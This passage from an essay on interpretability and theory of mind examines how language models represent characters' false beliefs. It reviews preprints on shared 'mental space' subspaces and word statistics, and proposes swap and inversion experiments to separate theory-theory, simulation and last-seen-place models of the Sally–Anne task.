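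The results also fit poorly with a pure last-seen model. When Anna's belief depended on which of two people she had seen painting the cup, changing whom she saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases. When the text stated her belief, adding a clause about what she could see left the answer unchanged in 95% to 100% of cases. Yet inferred and stated beliefs largely share a subspace. If that subspace held only what Anna had seen, it should not contain stated beliefs. A defender of simpler processes could say that the network copies whatever colour the text attaches to Anna, but that would explain only the stated beliefs.

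### Pictures, yesterday and hypotheticals

A belief is one of many contexts in which things can differ from how they actually are. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued that portraits, memories, beliefs and hypotheticals all work the same way. A phrase such as "in the painting" or "Anna believes" opens a *mental space*, and the listener assigns values to things within it. Formal semantics treats these contexts separately because they follow different rules. For example, someone can believe that Mark Twain was a novelist without believing that Samuel Clemens was, although they were the same man, whereas swapping the names in "Yesterday, Mark Twain gave a lecture" can't change whether the sentence is true.

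Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, another preprint from July, tested whether language models treat these contexts alike. A typical item describes a cup that is blue in reality but green in a painting, then mentions the cup again. Other items use beliefs, dreams, films, reported speech, the past and hypotheticals. The main experiments used three models with about 3 billion parameters each. The researchers trained a subspace with distributed alignment search (DAS) to control the colour in one context, then applied it unchanged to others. They scored the result with a transfer index:

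index = (success in other contexts − random success) / (success in the same context − random success)

The random rate comes from a random subspace of the same size, which changed the answer 28% to 38% of the time. In Qwen, the trained subspace worked every time in its own context and 81% to 85% of the time in others, for an index of 0.73. Pythia scored 0.89 and Falcon 0.71. The researchers had set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism. All three averages are above that threshold, but the range over three training runs extends below it for Qwen and Falcon.

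Belief did not stand out from the other contexts. Transfer between belief and hypothetical contexts was slightly higher than the usual transfer between different kinds of context, and paintings were the partial exception. A subspace trained on the past also worked on the future 81% to 90% of the time, although its training included no future contexts.

The claim about a shared router holds only if the swaps changed the answer by changing which colour the model selected. If they carried the colour itself, the transfer would show only that the contexts share a slot. Steele and colleagues ran a control with a third colour for paintings, and the inserted colour appeared in at most 13% of answers. They don't report that control for the transfers from one context to another, which are the basis of the claim. Their experiments with combined contexts make the missing control more important. In larger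 models, the router for what Alice used to believe had no effect on answers about what she believes now, and vice versa, although the two shared a slot. They interpret this as the network creating a new router for each combined context. That may be right, but it is hard to see why a router for hypotheticals should work on beliefs when a router for past beliefs doesn't work on present ones.

The choice of models limits what the transfer shows about false belief. In the preprint on belief, Steele and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model could not reliably keep a character's belief separate from reality, so they restricted their interventions to models of at least 7 billion parameters. The cross-context transfers come from the smaller models, which are poor examples of successful mindreaders. The transfers are still evidence about how those models handle phrases like "Alice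 believes".

The most surprising result in the mental-spaces preprint comes from a test without other contexts, in which the network was given a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. In Qwen, a subspace trained to control the *reported* colour always changed the report and never changed the recipient. A subspace trained to control the recipient always changed the recipient, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The colour Qwen reported was therefore partly separate from the colour it used to choose the recipient. The separation was weaker in Falcon, where the subspace for the report also changed the recipient 49% of the time. Pythia could not follow the rule, so the evidence comes from one sorting rule in two small models.

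### Answers that follow the wording

A network might also get false-belief questions right through associations between words, with none of the variables discussed so far. In the preprint *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) examined how much of people's behaviour such associations could explain. They gave 41 open models 192 passages, made up of 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios. In one scenario, David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or in front of him. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David looks for the wine in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two places.

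After a correction for multiple tests, only 14 of the models were sensitive to whether the character knew about the move. The best model scored 74.5%, and the average was 56.4%, barely above guessing. The 613 people who each completed one passage scored 82.7%. Larger models did better. These models are all modest by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

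The researchers then tried to predict each person's answer from a model's probabilities. For all 41 models, the predictions improved when the researchers also used whether the character saw the move, which would not have happened if the probabilities captured everything that people had used. These models' word statistics therefore don't account for the human effect, even though the models had read far more text than any person could.

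They did account for the effect of the verb. People and models both chose the original place more often after "thinks" than after "looks for", and the effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models. None of the causal models here predicts this, because David wants the wine and so B, V and D* all give the same answer for both verbs. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" weakly implies that the thought is wrong, which a network could learn from how people use the word. This bias raises accuracy when David missed the move but lowers it when he saw it. A test that used only false beliefs and only the word "thinks" would therefore overstate how well a model tracks what David knows.

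This also means that a mismatch flag, a component that becomes active when a representation is out of date, might respond partly to words that suggest something is out of date. Researchers could check by changing the verb while keeping what David saw fixed, then measuring the component again.

### Three readings of the shared machinery

The results fit fairly well with the idea of a general device for contexts that differ from reality. On this view, the network stores values in a common format and selects a context when it answers a question, with belief as one of the contexts. The shared slot is the best evidence for this, since it appears in several model families and survives most of the controls. In one instruction-tuned Qwen model, the slot also worked for beliefs about other people's beliefs, with transfers of 90% and 100%. Sahin's heads would add a general way of detecting that a representation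 is out of date. The claim that one *router* serves every context is much less secure.

A simulation theorist would expect a common format, because pretend inputs have to be in a form that the network's ordinary reasoning can use. The value slot is consistent with this, but two different routines could also store their results in one slot. The damage to entity tracking is better evidence for simulation theory, though it doesn't show whether the shared part is the routine itself or an earlier step.

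Theory-theory is also compatible with general storage, since a theory of mind could store its conclusions wherever the network stores other information. Slots and routers match part of Leslie's format, in which a description such as "the cup is blue" is separate from the attitude someone takes to it. The slot would hold the description and the router would select the attitude. But if the same machinery also handles what photographs show and how things were yesterday, it doesn't fit Leslie's claim that the mechanism is specialised.

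The general-device reading is probably the best description of how these networks store and select values, but it leaves open how they compute Sally's belief, which is what theory-theorists and simulation theorists disagree about. It also isn't strictly a model without beliefs, because a value in a general slot, selected by a router for Anna's point of view, could do everything that B is supposed to do.

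Part of B's role is to guide predictions about action. If beliefs behaved like the colours in the sorting task, swapping where Sally thinks the marble is would change the network's report of her belief but not its prediction of where she will look. The network would then use one state to describe her mind and another to predict her behaviour, which would be a serious problem for any model with a single belief variable. Neither preprint tests this with beliefs.

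## Which interventions separate the models

The causal models of how a network answers questions about Sally's marble each give the right answer in all eight stories. They differ in the variables between the story and the answer, so they sometimes predict different results for a swap. The eight stories make 64 ordered pairs of an original and a counterfactual, few enough to work out every prediction by hand.

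### Three swaps on 64 pairs

Three variables are worth comparing: B (where Sally thinks the marble is), K (whether she saw a move) and D* (whether the marble moved without her seeing). With o for the original story and c for the counterfactual, the predicted answers to "Where will Sally look?" are:

after swapping B: B_c

after swapping K: L_o xor K_c

after swapping D*: R_o xor D*_c

In two stories, Anne moves the marble while Sally is away. In the original, it goes from the basket to the box, so Sally wrongly thinks it is in the basket. In the counterfactual, it goes from the box to the basket, so she wrongly thinks it is in the box. Swapping B brings over her belief from the counterfactual, which changes the answer to "box". Swapping K leaves the answer as "basket" because Sally saw no move in either story. Swapping D* also leaves it as "basket" because the flag is 1 in both stories, so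 the model still reverses the marble's real location, the box. If a network answers "box" here, the swapped place doesn't hold K or D*.

The predictions for any two of these three swaps differ on 32 of the 64 pairs. Since there are only two possible answers, whenever the three predictions are not all the same, two match and the third differs. Which swap has the differing prediction depends on how the two stories differ.

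| Difference between the two stories | Number of pairs | Swap that stands alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting place, and the marble moves in both or neither | 16 | none |
| Different starting place only | 16 | B |
| The marble moves in only one story, same starting place | 16 | D* |
| Both differences | 16 | K |

A psychologist would naturally compare a story in which Sally sees the move with the same story in which she misses it. That pair belongs in the top row of the table, where the three swaps give identical predictions. A researcher who used only such pairs could therefore get a perfect score for B from a network that has only a mismatch flag.

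The version of the mismatch model that stores both places and uses the flag to choose between them is slightly harder to separate from the others. Swapping its flag still gives a different result from swapping B on 32 pairs, but it gives a different result from swapping K on only 24.

These results can show which variable a place in the network holds, but they don't distinguish between the theories of mindreading. A theory-theorist who posits B usually posits K as well, since a belief has to come from something Sally perceived. The simulation model also contains both, with the same equations. Even D* could belong to a theory of mind, because in Stich and Nichols's later hybrid account the mindreader also starts from their own view of the world and corrects for what Sally missed.

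Theory-theory and simulation theory differ on whether the same routine computes both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is. Swapping values between stories about Sally can't distinguish the two theories, because they predict the same answer for every pair of stories.

### Inverting the routine

A mechanism intervention can settle it, because it changes the routine rather than a value. The simulation model computes the marble's real location as place(L, M) and Sally's belief as place(L, K). The theory model in its simplest form uses place for the real location and a separate routine for beliefs. Geiger and colleagues define a kind of intervention that turns a mechanism into its own negation, and applied to place it gives

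place′(x, m) = 1 − place(x, m)

The network now outputs "box" wherever it would have output "basket", and vice versa. Under both models, its answers about where the marble is change in all eight stories. Its answers about where Sally will look change in all eight stories under the simulation model and in none under the theory model.

Inverting the routine is a better test than damaging it in other ways, because inversion changes every answer that depends on the routine. Some other kinds of damage leave the answers about Sally in the false-belief stories intact even if the network simulates.

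However, the mismatch model also predicts eight changed beliefs, because it computes the real location first and then reverses it if necessary. To distinguish it from the simulation model, a researcher can leave the routine unchanged and reverse only its result, R, after the network computes it. In the simulation model, Sally's belief doesn't depend on R, so the answers about her stay the same. In the mismatch model, those answers change in all eight stories, or in six if the model stores both places.

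The opposite result, in which an inversion changes every answer about Sally and none about reality, isn't evidence against simulation. Inverting K, the filter in both models, has the same effect.

In a network, the researcher could invert a routine by reflecting the outputs of the components that carry it out. If y is a component's output, u is the direction (of length 1) along which its outputs for "basket" and "box" differ, and q is the midpoint between them, then the edited output is

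y_new = y − 2((y − q) · u)u

Applying the edit twice gives back y, which is a useful check on the code. The edit has to come before the component adds its output to the residual stream. Steele and colleagues found that beliefs and facts share a subspace in the residual stream, so reflecting that subspace could change both answers even if two separate routines wrote to it.

### Whether a shared routine is a theory

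Suppose inverting place does change every answer about Sally. A theory-theorist can reply that a theory of mind uses the same routine. Applying the theory requires working out what follows from what Sally saw, and it would be wasteful for a network to learn twice that a move puts the marble in the other container. If this reply is right, the two accounts again predict the same result. Philosophers call this general problem the threat of collapse, the worry that simulation is just one way of having a tacit theory.

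In a long 1992 footnote, Stich and Nichols discussed a point Jerry Fodor had made to them. Fodor had noted that a person's decision-making system might itself consult an internal theory of decision, so anyone who ran that system offline to predict other people would also be using a theory. Stich and Nichols decided that this would still support simulation theory, because theory-theory requires the predictor to store the theory outside the system that makes their own decisions. They admitted that this distinction was "a bit odd", since simulation theorists had presumably not expected to find a theory inside the decision-making system. But it is easy to apply to a network, where a routine used both to decide and to predict others' decisions counts as simulation, whatever the routine contains.

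Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, thinks this saves the dispute by making it unimportant. She imagines disconnecting her heart, feeding it pretend inputs and watching it to predict how fast someone else's heart will beat after three flights of stairs. The size of her heart, its layout and the resilience of its muscle would each affect a whole class of predictions, just as a separate axiom would in a written theory of the heart. She would therefore have a tacit theory of hearts on Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which requires only that causes inside a person mirror the structure of the theory. The same goes for a disconnected mind. Under Stich and Nichols's rule, someone who carried a spare mind for making predictions would be using a theory, while someone who disconnected part of their only mind would be simulating. Heal doesn't see why anything central to the philosophy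 of mind should depend on that difference.

It is fairly realistic to expect something like her spare mind in a transformer, which may need a second copy of the routine in later layers to work out Sally's belief. The two copies could follow the same algorithm step by step, yet inverting one would not affect the other. The test would then give the result that the theory model predicts, although a simulationist who cares more about resemblance than shared parts might still count the network as simulating Sally.

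Davies proposed a way to avoid the collapse. He suggested that when I simulate Sally, I imagine that the marble is in the basket, not that I believe it is. The steps of my reasoning then connect thoughts about marbles, so the mechanism behind them can't embody principles of psychology. Heal objects that the whole process still begins with a thought about what Sally believes or has seen and ends with another thought about her. The dependence of the second thought on the first justifies talk of a tacit theory, whatever happens in between. Davies and Stone resist the collapse as theory-theorists, so simulationists aren't the only ones who want to keep the two accounts apart.

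Other replies to the collapse argument differ in how much they concede. Ravenscroft, in *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation*, argues that simulating someone's theoretical reasoning carries little risk of collapse, but that simulating their practical reasoning carries a very great risk if Hume was right about how such reasoning works. On the Humean view, a decision comes from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, which is close to the law that theory-theorists say we apply to other people. *Simulation, theory and collapse* concedes less, arguing that the collapse argument fails even against the version of simulation theory it targets.

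Under Ravenscroft's division, place is on the safer side because it is theoretical reasoning about an object and would work the same way in a story without people. The step from Sally's belief and desire to the container she opens is on the dangerous side. If a network used the same routine to choose its own move in the marble game and to predict hers, each camp could say the routine is the kind its theory describes.

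Heal's own solution is to treat the question as one about abilities rather than mechanisms. She holds that the ability to think about someone's thoughts extends the ability to think about what those thoughts are about, whereas theory-theorists, as she describes them, take the two abilities to be separable. No definition of tacit knowledge makes the first view imply the second, so on this reading the collapse argument can't start. She is willing to grant that people know generalities, such as that beliefs and desires lead to action, but she denies that they have a theory specific enough for them to derive what follows from particular beliefs and desires. To find that out, she thinks, one has to think the thoughts through oneself.

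Heal also warned that it is very hard to say when two "cognitive structures" are the same, and wondered what would happen if the brain turned out to be "a great connectionist tangle". But the collapse argument casts more doubt on the labels than on the experiment. We can still test whether inverting place changes the network's answers about Sally, and the result shows whether the network needs separate machinery to work out what follows from what she saw. If it doesn't, theory-theorists and simulationists can still argue over what to call the routine, but little will remain at this step of the claim that reasoning about minds has its own store of rules.

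### What Sally heard, worked out or failed to recognise

The last-seen place V needs different treatment, because no swap in the eight stories separates it from B. The stories need new inputs.

Testimony is the simplest intervention. If Anne telephones Sally and truthfully says where the marble is, Sally's belief then matches reality, but the place where she last saw the marble doesn't change. B and V therefore differ only in the two of the eight stories where Sally missed a move. If Anne lies and Sally believes her, B and V differ in the other six. Using both kinds of call gives every story at least one version in which B and V differ.

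Inference works similarly. Sally comes back, looks into the basket and finds it empty. If she knows the marble must be in one of the two containers, she now thinks it is in the box, although she has never seen it there.

Varying Sally's desire rules out a cruder model in which her search depends only on what she saw. That model predicts that she will search V even in a game she loses by finding the marble, and it gets the container wrong in all eight stories of that kind. But varying her desire doesn't separate V from B, because a slightly longer rule could combine V with her desire just as the belief model combines B with it.

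The most interesting case involves one object under two descriptions. While Sally is away, Anne wraps the marble in brown paper and puts the parcel back in the basket. Sally returns and watches Anne move the parcel to the box. The box is now the last place where Sally encountered the marble, because the marble is in the parcel. Since she doesn't know what the parcel contains, she still thinks that her marble is in the basket. Apperly and Butterfill's notion of registration doesn't include *how* a person thinks of an object, so it gives the wrong answer, the box. One could require that Sally recognise the object as her marble, but registration would then depend on how she thinks of it, which is the feature that was supposed to distinguish beliefs from registrations.

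A defender of behaviour rules can accept all these stories and add a clause to the rules for each one. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk raised this logical problem about chimpanzees. To credit someone with seeing the food, a chimpanzee must first notice something observable, such as which way the person is facing. A rule that goes directly from that cue to the prediction would work just as well, so the answers alone never require us to add a mental state in between.

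Interventions can help show whether a network uses a common state or separate rules to answer questions about what Sally thinks and does. Suppose that Sally can learn where the marble is in three ways (seeing, hearing from Anne, working it out) and that we ask three questions (where she thinks it is, which container she will open, what she would tell a friend). A network with a separate rule for each combination needs nine links between information and answer, while one that passes everything through a single state needs only six, three leading in and three leading out. A researcher can take the state from a story in which Anne tells Sally by telephone, insert it into one in which Sally only watched, and ask each question in turn. If the network has nine separate rules, most of these transfers should fail. If they all succeed, there is a common state with the causes and effects of a belief,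 though a sceptic can still refuse to call it one.

### One set of weights

"The same routine" is harder to define for a transformer than for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mechanism as *used* when it performs its primary function and *reused* when it does something else, as when someone uses the visual system to picture a banana. In a network trained on text, no attention head has an obvious primary function, because the training text includes descriptions of both where things are and where people think those things are from the start, and all the weights are trained to predict the next token. For a network, "reuse" means little more than that two computations share components.

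Some sharing is also trivial. Goldman pointed out that if Lisa is looking at a banana while I picture the Golden Gate Bridge, we are both using our visual systems, but I am not simulating what Lisa sees. Similarly, heads that copy words from one position to another will help answer questions about marbles, Sally and nearly everything else. Damaging them will spoil all those answers, so the damage gives us no evidence about mindreading.

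This happened in the best-known attempt to find the weights behind theory of mind. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, estimated how sensitive each weight was by averaging its squared gradient over a set of theory-of-mind stories:

sensitivity of weight i = (1/n) Σ gᵢ²

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on one story with respect to that weight, and the sum runs over n stories. They took the most sensitive weights, left out those that were also important for ordinary web text, and set the remainder to the average of the other weights in the same matrix. Changing as little as 0.001% of the weights was enough to lower scores. In Llama 3 8B, the average over eight kinds of story fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, while changing randomly chosen weights had no such effect.

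The damage extended well beyond beliefs. Most of the models also did worse on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and the affected models became worse at repeating a passage of text. The results on stories about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" are even stronger evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the false-belief version fell only from 68.5% to 67.0%, but it fell from 94.5% to 69.0% when the character knew what was really in the bag. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, accuracy on the false-belief version rose from 87.5% to 96.0%.

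Wu and colleagues trace the effect to rotary position encoding, which represents the distance between two tokens by rotating their queries and keys. The sensitive weights contribute to the rotation frequencies that matter most. Changing them also diverts some of the attention that heads normally place on the first token to the wrong words. Jamba-1.5-Mini, which doesn't use this encoding, had no comparable set of weights, and its average score rose slightly after the edit. Co-author Denghui Zhang says in a Stevens Institute of Technology news release that language models use these patterns "to form internal 'beliefs'", but it is safer to conclude that a network that loses track of word order will do badly on anything that depends on it, including who did what while Sally was out. The reported drops are probably somewhat too large, because for each model the researchers tried a range of edit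 sizes and kept the one that hurt theory-of-mind scores most.

A researcher who ran this edit as a test of sharing could easily mistake the result for simulation, since answers about both beliefs and facts would get worse. The same doubt applies to the finding by Tsvilodub and colleagues that removing units selected with belief stories also hurt entity tracking. Inversion is less ambiguous because it predicts a particular wrong answer in every story. If an edit merely disrupts the network, its answers will become random choices between basket and box, and on average only four of the eight will change.

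### Mixed models

A real network may not fit any one of these models on every story. It might use a last-seen rule for simple stories and something closer to a belief variable when Anne telephones. The swaps for each model would then succeed part of the time, and an average success rate of 70% would not show whether that model was mostly right or completely wrong.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) offers a way to state such a hypothesis exactly. The method divides the possible inputs into groups and assigns each group to its own causal model. For each input, only the assigned model's variables have values. Inputs that no model explains go to a trivial one, whose only intermediate variable is the finished answer. The *strength* of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs that don't go to the trivial model,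 and its *faithfulness* is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). One can always raise faithfulness by assigning more inputs to the trivial model, which lowers strength. If every input goes there, faithfulness is perfect but the hypothesis gives no information about how the network works.

To choose the groups, Pîslar and colleagues run the swaps for each model on every pair of inputs. For each model, they start with the inputs whose swaps succeed most often and add more until the average success rate would drop below a set threshold. They assign the largest group to its model and repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs. They tried this on GPT-2 small after training it on two toy tasks, adding three numbers and evaluating 64 logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". For the logical task at layer 10, when every swap had to succeed, the single models explained at most half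 of the inputs, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. With a threshold of 80%, both single and combined models covered all the inputs, so combining models helped only under strict thresholds.

For Sally's stories, the method could show whether the belief model's failures fall into a recognisable group, such as all the stories with a telephone call. A small group may not separate the models, however. In a group of two stories that differ only in whether Sally is watching, the swaps for B, K and D* all predict the same answers, so a network that used any one of them would fit all three models perfectly. The procedure also picks groups for their high scores, so a researcher should test them on new stories.

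This kind of mixture differs from the hybrids that philosophers defend, such as Stich and Nichols's account, which uses both theory and simulation in a single explanation. One causal model can represent such a hybrid if self and other share some mechanisms but not all. Testing it requires inverting the mechanisms one at a time.

### A design for the experiment

The experiment needs a model with open weights that correctly answers questions about both the marble and Sally in nearly all versions of the eight stories. Names, objects and containers should vary, with some of each held back for testing. The container mentioned first should also vary, because the lookback study found that a network can store "the first drink" where one would expect "beer".

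The researcher begins with stories that don't mention Sally, in which Anne either moves the marble or leaves it where it is. The researcher uses only these stories to identify the components that compute the marble's location, and settles on them before looking at any answers about beliefs. Choosing components because they affect answers about both location and belief would assume in advance that the two share components, and excluding components that affect both would assume that they don't.

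The next step is to run value swaps on the full set of stories and score each of the four groups of 16 pairs separately. A margin of five percentage points in each group takes 738 independent swaps, or 2,952 in total. These scores show whether some place in the network behaves like B, K or D*.

The researcher then inverts the place routine and, in a separate run, reverses only its result R. To check the inversion, the researcher looks at the answers about reality, which should change in nearly every story. If they don't, the researcher hasn't found the whole routine, and the answers about Sally are uninformative.

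This test separates Sally's belief about where the marble is from the place she last saw it. In the original story, the marble stays in the basket while Sally watches. In the counterfactual, Anne moves it to the box while Sally is away, then telephones to tell her. The researcher takes the counterfactual's state at the location in the network that passed the value swaps and inserts it into the original. The table gives each model's prediction, with the number of stories out of eight in which the answer changes.

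| Intervention and question | Theory with its own routine | Simulation | Last-seen place | Mismatch flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value swaps: which variable fits? | B | B | V (same as B) | D* |
| Invert place: where is the marble? | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Invert place: where will Sally look? | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Reverse R only: where will Sally look? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Insert the state from the telephone story: where will Sally look? | box | box | basket | basket |

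A location in the model that held only the final answer would also pass the telephone swap. To rule this out, the researcher can change the original story to a game that Sally loses if she finds the marble. Inserting the belief that the marble is in the other container should then make her open the basket.

A few controls would help rule out general damage to the network. Reflecting the same components along a random direction should change few answers. Inverting place should not affect how well the network repeats a passage or answers questions about who owns the marble. A more demanding control uses a story about a lamp that starts on or off and a person who either presses the switch or doesn't, with the same formula as for the marble. If inverting place also reverses the answers about the lamp, the network has a general routine for applying changes. Sally's belief could still depend on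 that routine, but so might almost anything else that changes in a story, and the result would be much weaker evidence for a special link between understanding Sally and understanding her situation.

Some networks would match none of the columns. If the inversion and the reversal of R each changed all eight of a network's answers about Sally, but the network passed the telephone swap, it would probably be starting from reality and correcting for what Sally missed, while still keeping her belief in a separate state. If the inversion changed all eight answers, the reversal of R changed none, and the telephone swap gave "basket", the network would be using its ordinary reasoning about objects to keep track of what Sally last saw. Simulation theory describes this kind of reuse, but the network would have no beliefs to attribute to her.
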